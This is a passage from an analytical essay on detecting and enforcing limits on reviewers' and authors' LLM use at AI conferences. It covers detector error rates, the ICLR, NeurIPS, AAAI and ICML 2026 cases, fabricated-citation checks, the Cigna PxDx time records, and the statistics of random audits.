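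Under a ban, the problem is instead that many breaches go unnoticed. Pangram labelled 74.7 percent of the polished reviews "Human", so it would miss most people who broke a ban by polishing their reviews with AI. GPTZero missed only 10.5 percent of them, but its 1 percent error rate on purely human reviews is far too high to justify accusations at a large conference.

Enforcing a ban on the "Mixed" label as well as "AI" would catch more AI polishing, but also people who used an ordinary writing aid. When Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from the proofreading tool Grammarly in 100 human-written reviews, Pangram labelled 11 of them "Mixed" and none "AI". ICML's conservative policy excused inadvertent AI use in spelling checkers, so some reviewers flagged this way might have had a valid defence.

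### One error rate, two very different results

Suppose a conference with a polishing-only rule receives 75,000 reviews and uses Pangram to look for fully AI-written ones. Assume that reviewers polished 40 percent of the reviews with an LLM and otherwise followed the rule. The table compares two assumptions about how many reviews an LLM wrote entirely. All of these shares are hypothetical.

| | If 20% are fully AI-written | If 2% are fully AI-written |
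|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-written reviews | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Polished reviews | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Reviews written without AI | 30,000 | 43,500 |
| Correct flags (98.3% of AI-written reviews) | about 14,700 | about 1,475 |
| Wrong flags (3.1% of polished reviews) | 930 | 930 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 94% | 61% |

If fewer than about 1.3 percent of reviews were fully AI-written, most of the flags would be wrong.

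GPTZero would do worse, because it also flags some reviews written without AI. In the 2 percent case, it would produce about 1,440 correct flags and 1,455 wrong ones. An error rate of 0.4 percent on polished text, Huang and colleagues' best result on the harder reviews, would cut the wrong flags to 120, which is still a lot of people to accuse of misconduct.

A conference could also require two detectors to agree. Pangram and GPTZero would both flag about 32 of the 30,000 polished reviews if their mistakes were independent, and 930 if they made the same mistakes. The true number is probably in between, because both detectors respond to style, so a conference would need to test the lower figure before relying on it.

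### Were 21 percent of ICLR's reviews AI-generated?

In November 2025, the computer scientist Graham Neubig offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan ICLR's 2026 submissions and reviews for AI text. Pangram Labs, which makes an AI-text detector, took up the offer and screened 75,800 reviews, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025). *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 of them were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

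Pangram Labs used a model called EditLens, which places each text in one of five categories from fully human to fully AI-generated. As a check, it ran the model on ICLR's 2022 reviews. EditLens classified about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated.

This is good evidence that the detector rarely mistakes purely human reviews for AI-generated ones. It doesn't show how the detector labels reviews written with some AI help, because the 2022 reviews predate ChatGPT. Saha and colleagues object that the 21 percent probably includes many reviews of mixed origin. In their tests, Pangram gave the label "AI" rather than "Mixed" to over 90 percent of the reviews expanded from human key points and about 20 percent of those an LLM had polished without safeguards against adding content.

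If 10 percent of ICLR's reviews were LLM expansions of the reviewers' own notes and 40 percent were carefully polished, then at the error rates above, the expansions would account for about 9.3 percentage points of the 21 percent and the polished reviews for about 1.2. Only about half of the 21 percent would then be reviews that an LLM wrote from the paper alone. The assumed shares could easily be wrong, but the detector's labels can't rule them out.

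Emi offers another argument that reviewers had delegated their judgment. Papers got higher scores in reviews with more AI text, and if reviewers had only reworded their own opinions, the average score should have stayed the same. This is suggestive, but reviewers who use an LLM may differ from the rest. Those with little time or expertise, for example, might be both more lenient and more likely to want help.

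Pangram Labs said it did not intend to call out individual offenders, since ICLR allowed some LLM use, but it published a label for each review on a public website. It accepted that it should quantify its error rate before recommending the tool for rejecting papers or punishing reviewers. Emi compares that error rate to those of DNA and drug tests, but the comparison covers only cases where the tool confuses fully human and fully AI-generated text. An error of a few percentage points may be tolerable in an estimate for the whole conference, but a wrong label on one review can lead the paper's authors to dismiss a careful reviewer.

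ICLR ran two detectors on all of its reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. It called the accuracy of such systems "far from perfect" and did not want to penalise people whose judgments were sound. Area chairs were to treat the flag as one aspect of a review's quality, and ICLR said it would drop reviewers from its pool if they repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews.

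### The NeurIPS position papers

The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results, required each paper to be "substantially written by human authors" and allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. In June, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it was rejecting 178 of the 969 submissions without review and requesting evidence of compliance for another 123.

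A detector is better suited to checking this rule than a rule on reviewers' judgment, because this rule concerns who wrote the text. The organisers also had much more text to test. Pangram divides a long document into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and classifies each one. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags.

On the normal setting, 28.2 percent of the submissions scored 100 percent. For comparison, the organisers tested 159 pre-ChatGPT papers, dated 2022, from FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing. All scored below 50 percent.

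A detector can flag a large window of text when an LLM wrote only part of it, so the organisers switched to windows of about 100 words. With this change, the share of papers scoring 90 percent or more fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent. The detector also missed more LLM-written text. Three of the ten papers that the organisers had ChatGPT write as a test scored below 90 percent.

They then combined the scores with other information:

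| Score | Additional condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one scoring this high | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or declared no use | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

When a detector checks a paper in many windows, a wrongful rejection can be much less likely than a wrong flag on any one window. Suppose an author writes a 6,000-word paper and has an LLM polish it. The paper has 60 windows, and if Pangram has a 3 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one, the author can expect about two wrong flags. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more wrong flags is far below one in a trillion. Saha and colleagues therefore say that their results need not contradict the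 NeurIPS decisions.

But the same person wrote all 60 windows, and a style that triggers one false flag may trigger them throughout. In the worst case, Pangram would flag nearly every window from a few authors and none from anyone else. If the error rate averages 3 percent per window, up to 3.3 percent of honest papers could then score 90 percent or more. The true rate for whole papers could be anywhere from almost zero to 3.3 percent. The 3 percent figure is also uncertain here because it comes from reviews of about 350 words.

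The FAccT papers don't show how often Pangram wrongly flags human writing polished by an LLM, because nobody had polished them with one. The organisers did test polishing on ten 100-word passages, and Pangram flagged none. But if its true error rate were 3 percent, it would still flag none of the ten about three quarters of the time. A test on a few hundred whole papers from before ChatGPT, each polished by an LLM, would have measured this error rate at modest cost.

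The extra conditions vary in how much they add. The FAccT results are most relevant to authors who said they had used no AI, since papers written without it almost never score 50 percent. The condition about other rejected papers is weaker than it looks, because an honest author whose style Pangram mistakes for AI would get high scores on every paper, and the rule would treat each score as support for the others. The 77 papers in the top group had no additional evidence against them, and their authors normally could not appeal. It would have been fairer to give them the same chance to produce evidence as the 123.

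### Short texts and mathematics

A peer review is usually too short to benefit from many windows, and a single result can be unstable. A reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI, and Pangram labelled a passage of about 300 words from his essay fully AI-written. When deBoer entered the whole 5,000-word essay, Pangram labelled it fully human (deBoer, 2026, *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*). An editor who pastes in only the suspicious paragraph of a review may get a different answer from one who pastes in the whole review.

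Detectors' errors on mathematical text are mostly failures to flag AI writing. Pangram 4's developer reports that it catches over 99 percent of AI text with a false positive rate of 0.004 percent. When Huang and colleagues gave it AI-written proofs as text extracted from PDFs, it caught only 32.4 percent. Extraction destroys the formatting of the formulas, which contains useful clues. A low score for a theoretical paper is therefore poor evidence that its author wrote the proofs.

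### Uses that survive the errors

Detectors are most useful for estimating totals. In the example where LLMs wrote 20 percent of the reviews, Pangram would flag 20.9 percent, which is close to the true share even though 930 flags would be wrong. In the 2 percent example, it would flag 3.2 percent, overstating the share by about 60 percent. An organiser who knows the error rates can correct for them, but also needs a rough idea of how many reviewers use LLMs only to polish their writing.

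Changes in a detector's flag rate over time are easier to trust. Huang and colleagues ran their detector on one proof and one prose passage from each paper in a sample of arXiv mathematics preprints. It flagged fewer than 1 in 10,000 passages from before ChatGPT. By August 2026, it flagged 17.6 percent of the proofs and 23.1 percent of the prose passages. Random errors can't explain an increase of that size, although the figures don't measure how much of their thinking the mathematicians delegated.

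The other good use of detectors is choosing which cases a person should examine. A wrong flag then takes up some of an area chair's time instead of damaging a reviewer's reputation. For suspected LLM-written papers, ICLR let detectors pick the candidates but took action only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as an invented reference. For reviews, however, the flag itself could count towards a judgment of low quality. An area chair who knows that two detectors have flagged a review may also read it less charitably. To reduce this bias, a conference could mix some unflagged reviews into the list and ask area chairs to check them all for specific defects before telling them which ones the detectors had picked.

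## Creating records and audits that show who did the judging

When a review cites a paper that does not exist, an editor can confirm this with a search, without an AI detector. The editor also doesn't have to show that an LLM invented the citation, because a reviewer who cites a paper claims that it exists, and that claim is false no matter who or what wrote it.

### Punishing the false statement

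In November 2025, ICLR said it would reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. Undisclosed use is hard to prove, and ICLR said in the same announcement that it would not act on a detector's result alone. The organisers could, however, prove that a paper cited invented references.

ICLR used software to look up each submission's references in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The software often flagged real works, such as a foreign-language paper whose title the authors had translated into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs checked them all again, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a reference confirmed to be fabricated and let authors appeal. In total, it rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds, without deciding on their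 merits. It says the reference checks partly explain why the rate was higher than in past years.

The human checks were essential at this scale. If each submission cited 50 works, the software had to look up almost a million references, and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced nearly 1,000 false alarms.

ACL, a computational linguistics conference, used a similar process in 2026 and rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted. Its statement applies the rule to invented references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". This makes the rule much easier to enforce, since authors gain nothing by arguing that the mistake was their own.

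Records still need someone to check them. More than 100 fake citations got past the reviewers of a leading AI conference, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. GPTZero, which found them, was promoting a new citation checker at the time, but anyone can verify its examples.

Reviews are harder to police this way than papers because many reviews cite nothing. But reviewers do make claims about the paper. If a review criticises an experiment that the paper does not contain, an area chair can confirm the error in minutes. One such error may be an honest mistake, but several in the same review suggest that the reviewer did not read the paper, which is a serious failure whether or not they used an LLM.

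An accused person should have a chance to produce the source before any penalty, because a search can miss an obscure thesis or a deleted web page. Someone who read the work can usually send a copy or say where they found it.

This method only catches delegation that produces a falsehood. If a reviewer has an LLM write the whole review and then checks every reference, catching the delegation requires evidence of how the reviewer did the work.

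### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of such evidence comes from health insurance and predates today's AI. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a system the US insurer Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. A computer flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

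Company documents reportedly showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At five minutes each, those claims would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, defended it by saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that having doctors review each one would cost more.

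On that view, Cigna exercised its medical judgment once, when it wrote the list. That is reasonable for uniform cases, but a list can't take account of an individual patient. Dopke's signature was on the denial of Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed a deficiency. An independent doctor who read the medical record found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

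Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the system. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's words do not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

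This is a useful precedent for rules that reserve a decision for a person, but it is not a finding that Cigna broke its promise. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that a judge at this stage asks only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim. Cigna (2025) has since denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027.

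The ruling also shows that whoever holds the records has an advantage. Cigna's medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The three suspected that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but had no evidence, so Drozd dismissed their claims about the system. A rule that requires time records should therefore let the people affected see their own.

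### What time can prove

Time records can rule out individual review, but they are weak evidence that it happened. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short shows the file wasn't individually reviewed. A file that stayed open for 20 minutes proves very little, because the doctor may have been doing something else.

A conference could use the same reasoning by recording when a reviewer first downloads a paper and when they submit the review. A gap of four minutes would be hard to explain, but a gap of two weeks wouldn't establish who did the judging.

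Cigna had its figures because it sent doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Such scorecards can encourage the rushed reviews they later reveal. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that managers cared more about speed than accuracy. Day had been catching errors in patients' files, such as the wrong name or body part, and said the company responded by putting her on a performance plan and warning her to work faster. An institution that wants honest time records should withhold them from whoever sets output targets and use them only to find cases that were handled impossibly fast.

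### Draft histories and questions

A draft history is more informative than timing data because it can show which ideas a person had before an LLM became involved. NeurIPS requested draft histories for the 123 position papers that its detector had scored between 80 and 90 percent. Authors had to link to an online version of the paper with its editing history and identify a draft from before they used AI, the draft just after the AI's largest edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

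This is the right comparison for a rule that allows AI only for polishing, and a detector can't make it. But NeurIPS put the burden of proof on authors, and its published policy for the track did not tell them to keep a version history. An honest author whose program saved only the latest version could not produce one. NeurIPS said it might consider equivalent evidence, which helps. It also said it expects such audit trails to become the default. Until they do, an institution that requires a version history should announce this before the work begins.

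Draft histories also take away some privacy, because they can contain abandoned arguments, co-authors' private comments and the hours at which someone works. A reviewer's history may include a blunt first reaction to a colleague's paper. The objection is stronger for judges, since their drafts are part of the deliberation that courts keep secret. The least intrusive arrangement is for people to keep their own histories and hand them over only if someone questions a particular piece of work. The institution should delete its copy once it has decided the case.

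Asking the person questions, as Florida does with engineers, requires no stored data. The conversation has to be live, because a reviewer could paste an emailed question into an LLM. It should also happen within a week or two of the review, with the paper and any notes at hand, so that it doesn't become a test of memory. Even then, it is harder on people who are nervous or speaking a second language, so an editor should treat hesitation as weak evidence.

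The larger burden is time. Fifteen minutes of questioning for each of 75,000 reviews would take 18,750 hours, not counting the time needed to arrange calls across time zones. Doing this for 1 percent of the reviews would take under 200 hours, which a large conference could manage.

### Tools that the institution supplies and logs

An institution can avoid reconstructing what happened by supplying the LLM itself and keeping a log. NeurIPS tested this in 2026 with an LLM built into OpenReview, the website where its reviewers work. For each paper, the organisers randomly assigned a participating reviewer to one of three conditions:

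| Condition | LLM help |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Open-ended use of the supplied LLM, with minimal guidance |
| 3 | Use of the supplied LLM with more structured guidance |

Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. Only consenting reviewers took part, and only on papers whose authors had also consented. NeurIPS describes the design but reports no results, so it is too early to say whether structured guidance keeps reviewers from delegating their judgment.

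The experiment logs everything reviewers type and everything the LLM returns, but replaces all names with random strings. That suits research, because people behave more naturally when nobody can punish them for what they ask. To enforce its rules, an institution would need a way to link a log to a person. It could store the key that matches strings to names separately and use it only when it has a stated reason to examine a review, so that reviewers aren't afraid to ask basic questions.

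A log linked in this way would settle many cases that other evidence can't. If a reviewer declares that they used AI only for editing, but the log contains the request "list this paper's main weaknesses" followed by four points that all appear in the review, the declaration is false. If the log instead contains the reviewer's own four points and a request to correct the grammar, that is good evidence that the points did not come from the supplied tool.

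But logs cover only what happens inside the tool. A reviewer who used no AI and one who used ChatGPT in another window would both leave an empty log. Reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment's first condition could also use ChatGPT this way, which would make the three conditions look more alike than they are.

Some reviewers will probably use AI tools other than the one supplied. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which workers preferred a commercial AI tool to the internal ones their employer had approved, and a survey of 48,340 people in which about half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy. A supplied tool therefore has to be about as good as the one people already pay for. Hidden markers in the downloadable copies of a paper may reveal some of the use that the log misses, when a reviewer uploads the file to another tool.

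### Official AI reviews

A conference that wants an LLM's opinion of a paper can get one openly, as AAAI did for its 2026 conference. AAAI clearly labelled its AI reviews, which gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that the system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper, using credits that OpenAI donated.

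The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The organisers saved the output of every stage for auditing, a record no conference has for its human reviewers, and they can use it to trace a bad criticism to the step that produced it.

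To test the system, the researchers planted 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The final reviews caught 64 percent of them, compared with 43 percent when the same kind of model reviewed each paper from a single prompt. They caught 76 percent of the errors in correctness but only 45 percent of those about significance.

People who used the reviews noticed the same weakness. On a five-point scale, survey respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points better than human ones for identifying technical errors, but 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues. Their most common written complaint was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. The survey was voluntary and run by the team that built the system, but Lu and colleagues found much the same split in finance, with both GPT-5 and an older model.

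Among the reviewers and chairs who responded, 49.4 percent agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 46.6 percent agreed that it had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find. These figures support using an AI review in addition to human reviews.

An official AI review also makes secret delegation less useful. The area chair already has a labelled machine opinion and gains little from another one under a person's name. However, the official review gives a lazy reviewer something to paraphrase. A conference should therefore withhold it until the human reviewers have submitted their own reviews, and keep both the original and any revised version of those, so that it has a record of who changed their mind after reading the AI review. Only 13.8 percent of the AAAI reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation,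 but people are poor judges of what influences them.

### Random audits

Most of this evidence stays unread unless somebody has a reason to look. Opposing lawyers exposed the two federal orders that the judges withdrew, but peer review has no opposing lawyers. Random audits can reach cases that nobody complains about, and being selected doesn't imply suspicion because everyone has the same chance of selection.

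Suppose a share *v* of all cases break the rule, and an auditor examines *n* cases drawn at random. Each case has a probability of 1 − *v* of being clean, so the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore:

P(at least one breach) = 1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of cases are breaches, an audit of ten cases has a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one. For a 90 percent chance, the auditor needs about 45 cases.

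| Share of cases that are breaches | Chance of finding one in 10 cases | Cases needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 230 |
| 5% | 40% | 45 |
| 10% | 65% | 22 |
| 20% | 89% | 11 |

The number of audits needed hardly depends on the total number of cases, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A conference with 75,000 reviews needs no more audits than a journal with 2,000, so even a small institution can detect a common breach.

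The formula applies only if auditors recognise every breach in the cases they check. They nearly always recognise invented citations but are much less reliable at recognising delegated judgment. If they recognise only half of the breaches, *v* falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and they need to check 91 cases for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If they recognise one in ten, they need 460. Auditors who only reread finished reviews could have a recognition rate this low, and finding no breaches would then be very weak evidence of compliance.

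The formula also assumes that auditors never mistake a clean case for a breach. If they wrongly flag 1 percent of clean cases, an audit of 45 clean cases has a 36 percent chance of reporting at least one breach.

Auditors should therefore examine things they can check. For a peer review, they could look up every reference, compare each alleged error with the paper, and then question the reviewer for 15 minutes. An insurer's regulator could randomly sample denials and ask how long each file was open. A court could have a librarian check the citations in a random sample of orders before publication, which would protect litigants who have no lawyer to check them.

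An audit large enough to detect a problem may still be too small to deter reviewers. If a conference audits 45 of 75,000 reviews, a reviewer who delegates one review has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of having it audited. If the conference audits 5 percent of reviews, a reviewer who delegates all six of theirs has a 26 percent chance of having at least one audited. The conference would then have to audit 3,750 reviews, so each check has to be quick.

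## Estimating how many people break the rule

The number of audits an institution needs depends on how common breaches are, and few institutions know this. ICML 2026 is the best-measured case so far. Kim and colleagues ran a randomized trial of its two policies, surveyed reviewers anonymously afterwards, and ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Before the conference, the organisers had asked a few dozen past reviewers whether they would obey a ban they didn't want. Agarwal and colleagues concluded from the answers that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", but advised taking them with "a giant grain of salt".

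### The randomized trial

The trial had two parts. In the paper-level part, Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and randomly moved 10 percent of them (1,686) to the conservative policy. The other 15,191 papers could still have reviewers of both kinds. Permissive-policy reviewers wrote about 34,000 reviews, all on these 15,191 papers, and accounted for roughly 60 percent of the reviews those papers received. This part of the trial therefore compared papers with no permissive-policy reviewers to papers where they were usually the majority.

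The reviewer-level part used people who had agreed to work under either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use. Of these, 1,008 were randomly assigned to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. The researchers then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

| Outcome | Papers moved to conservative policy | Papers left under permissive policy | Difference on the same paper (permissive minus conservative) |
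|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not applicable |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Quality as rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

The policy made almost no difference to scores, confidence or decisions. With 1,686 papers in the smaller group, the trial could still have missed a change of about two percentage points in the acceptance rate. Reviews were 5.5 to 7 percent longer under the permissive policy.

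Area chairs rated the reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy, by 0.08 points, in the paper-level comparison but not in the reviewer-level one. The reviewer-level estimate is uncertain by about 0.1 points either way, so it could easily have missed a difference that small. Review length may explain part of the difference, which fell to 0.04 points once the researchers adjusted for it. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022, evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

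### Three measures of compliance

Estimates of how many people broke the conservative policy differ enormously:

| Measure | What it counts | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marker in the review | Reviews | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Admitted any LLM use | Reviewers | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Admitted a forbidden use | Reviewers | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Classed by Pangram as AI or mixed | Reviews, by the paper's policy | 47.8% | 63.0% |

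For the permissive policy, only the 36.5 percent figure estimates breaches, because uses that ICML allowed could also set off the marker or the detector. The most common forbidden use was brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2 percent of reviewers under that policy). Of the same reviewers, 16.2 percent had an LLM draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8 percent had it identify strengths or weaknesses.

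The marker figure greatly underestimates total breaches, because the test detects only reviewers who gave the marked file to an LLM and kept the planted phrases.

The survey figure is probably too low as well. Only 165 of 732 reviewers responded, and ICML had excluded the people it caught. Reviewers with ICML's top "Gold" award made up 41 percent of respondents but 25 percent of all reviewers. Reweighting for awards barely changed the result (23.3 percent), but in both groups, reviewers who had followed the rule may have been more likely to reply. The survey also took place more than three months after ICML rejected 497 papers over this rule. Each reviewer had ticked a box on the review form affirming that they had "strictly followed" their assigned policy, so admitting LLM use also meant admitting a false statement.

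The totals are another possible sign of under-reporting. Of the 1,311 reviewers who answered the question about LLM use, 154 said they were unsure of their policy or skipped the question about it. Subtracting the other groups' users from the total leaves about 108 LLM users among these 154, or 70 percent. In an ordinary mix of reviewers from both policies, about 48 percent would have been users. Some of the extra users may have been permissive-policy reviewers who had forgotten their policy. But if all 154 had been under the conservative policy, the share admitting a breach would rise from 22.5 to 31 percent.

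The detector can be wrong in both directions. It does not flag most human reviews that an LLM has polished, so it misses breaches of a total ban, but it sometimes labels reviews corrected with an ordinary proofreading tool "Mixed". As an illustration, if Pangram had wrongly given this label to 11 percent of the honest reviews and had caught every real breach, about 41 percent of the reviews of conservative-policy papers would still have to be breaches to produce the observed 47.8 percent.

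The detector's figure is twice as high as the survey's, although other things being equal it should be lower. A reviewer who used an LLM for one of five reviews counts fully in the survey but adds only one suspicious review in five to the detector's total. One innocent explanation is that writing assistants now rewrite whole sentences, and a reviewer who accepts their suggestions may not think of this as using an LLM. That probably explains some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

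### How many did ICML catch?

Combining the marker with the survey gives a rough estimate of the share of rule-breakers caught. Of ICML's 17,310 main-track reviewers, 63.0 percent, or about 10,900, worked under the conservative policy.

1. ICML flagged 506 of them, or 4.6 percent.
2. That leaves about 10,400 reviewers. If 22.5 percent of them used an LLM, another 2,340 broke the rule without being caught.
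3. The total is about 2,850 violators, or 26 percent of the reviewers under the ban.
4. ICML therefore caught 506 of 2,850, or about 18 percent.

This estimate assumes that everyone ICML flagged broke the rule, which is safe given the marker's tiny error rate. It also assumes that survey respondents told the truth, that they were typical of the reviewers ICML hadn't caught, and that none of the flagged reviewers took part. The last assumption may be slightly wrong, because Kim and colleagues put the excluded group at 1 to 2 percent of all reviewers, and the 506 flagged reviewers would be nearly 3 percent. If the survey had also covered flagged reviewers, the share caught would be about 21 percent.

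Truthfulness matters much more:

| If this share of uncaught reviewers used an LLM | Share of all reviewers who broke the ban | Share of violators caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 22.5% (as admitted) | 26% | 18% |
| 31% (if everyone who named no policy was under the ban) | 34% | 14% |
| 50% | 52% | 9% |

Since the survey probably understates LLM use, the true share caught is more likely to be below 18 percent than above it.

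A violator's risk of being flagged depended on how they used the model, so the 18 percent figure doesn't apply to each violator. A reviewer who pasted only their own draft into ChatGPT to fix the grammar had practically no chance of being flagged, because the hidden instruction was in the paper. One who uploaded the paper and copied the answer into the review form ran a high risk, since most leading models usually followed the instruction. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the method may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses". To measure how well a marker works on those uses, an organiser would have to divide by the number of people who uploaded the file and copied from the output, which the survey didn't ask about.

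### Why reviewers broke the rules

Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who had used LLMs whether any of their use might have been inappropriate, and 527 answered. Those who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload and lack of time. Some wrote that they had felt overwhelmed and relied on an LLM more than they intended as a result. Many also said they hadn't known which uses were inappropriate.

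Confusion is a good explanation for breaches of the permissive policy, which had a long list of allowed and forbidden questions, but a weak one for breaches of the conservative policy, which banned LLMs at every stage. The researchers don't break the reasons down by policy, so it is unclear how often people under the ban gave each one.

Workload is a more plausible explanation for both groups. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, and the average main-track reviewer in 2026 wrote about five reviews. But reviewers who obeyed the rule also had many papers, and anyone explaining their own misconduct would rather blame an unreasonable workload than a lack of interest. A conference could measure the effect of workload by randomly assigning some reviewers fewer papers and comparing the share of their reviews that contain markers with other reviewers' share. Respondents recommended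 smaller loads and better matching of papers to expertise, which would be worth having even if they didn't improve compliance.

### Did the ban achieve anything?

One reading of these results is that the ban worked, though imperfectly. The best evidence comes from the reviewers who were randomly assigned to a policy. Pangram classed 48.2 percent of the conservative group's reviews as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent of the permissive group's. The groups were formed at random, so the 13-point gap is good evidence that the ban itself made some people stop using LLMs. Among 609 reviewers who explained why they hadn't used an LLM, 61.7 percent mentioned following the policy.

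The other reading is that the ban burdened honest reviewers without any benefit. Of the reviewers who used an LLM, 76.3 percent said it saved them time. Those who obeyed the ban gave up that help while many colleagues quietly used LLMs anyway, and the papers got the same scores and decisions either way. One survey respondent complained that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

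How much weight the equal scores can bear depends on how many people the ban affected. The trial measured the effect of being assigned a policy, and someone who ignores the assignment contributes nothing to that effect. To estimate what LLM use itself does to a score, one can divide the effect of the assignment by the difference in LLM use between the groups:

effect of LLM use ≈ effect of the policy / difference in LLM use

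This works only if the policy affected scores solely by changing LLM use. In the same-paper comparison, the policy's effect on scores was between −0.07 and 0.07 points, with 95 percent confidence. If the policies changed LLM use by 69 percentage points, as measured by the survey, LLM use of the kind seen at ICML moves the average score by at most about 0.1 points. If they changed it by only 13 percentage points, as measured by the detector, the effect could be as large as 0.55 points on a six-point scale, enough to matter. The true change in use is probably between the two, since the detector misses a lot of polishing and the survey compares people who mostly chose their policy. The trial is therefore decent evidence that a permissive policy like ICML's doesn't shift scores much, but weaker evidence that LLM use itself doesn't.

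LLM use could do harm even if its true average effect were zero. It could raise some papers' scores and lower others', changing which papers get in without changing the share accepted. Each paper got only one decision, so the trial can't show whether this happened. The trial also compared a ban with limited help, so its results don't show what would happen if reviewers were free to delegate everything.

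The first reading seems right about behaviour, and the second is right that the trial doesn't support the claim that a ban improves decisions. The better defence of a ban is that ICML made a promise to the authors who had required the conservative policy. With a ban that perhaps three quarters of reviewers obey, ICML keeps that promise much better than it would with no ban, but authors deserve to know that the promise is often broken.

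### What remains unknown about accuracy

The trial measured quality by the opinions of area chairs, who may prefer a fluent, detailed review even if its criticisms are wrong. Nobody checked whether reviewers under one policy found more real errors than those under the other. Users' own impressions are of little help. In the survey, 76.2 percent said an LLM had improved their reviews, but an earlier experiment cited by Kim and colleagues found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews by objective criteria.

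Research on reviews written entirely by AI doesn't settle the matter either. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They cite two other recent comparisons, which disagree. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria. Both of ICML's policies forbade reviews written entirely by AI. Rule writers still don't know whether a person with limited AI help catches more errors than the same person without it.

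A conference could test this by planting known errors in a few papers, with their authors' consent, and randomly assigning reviewers to each policy. It would need hundreds of reviews per policy, because human reviewers miss so many errors. In an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

### Other professions

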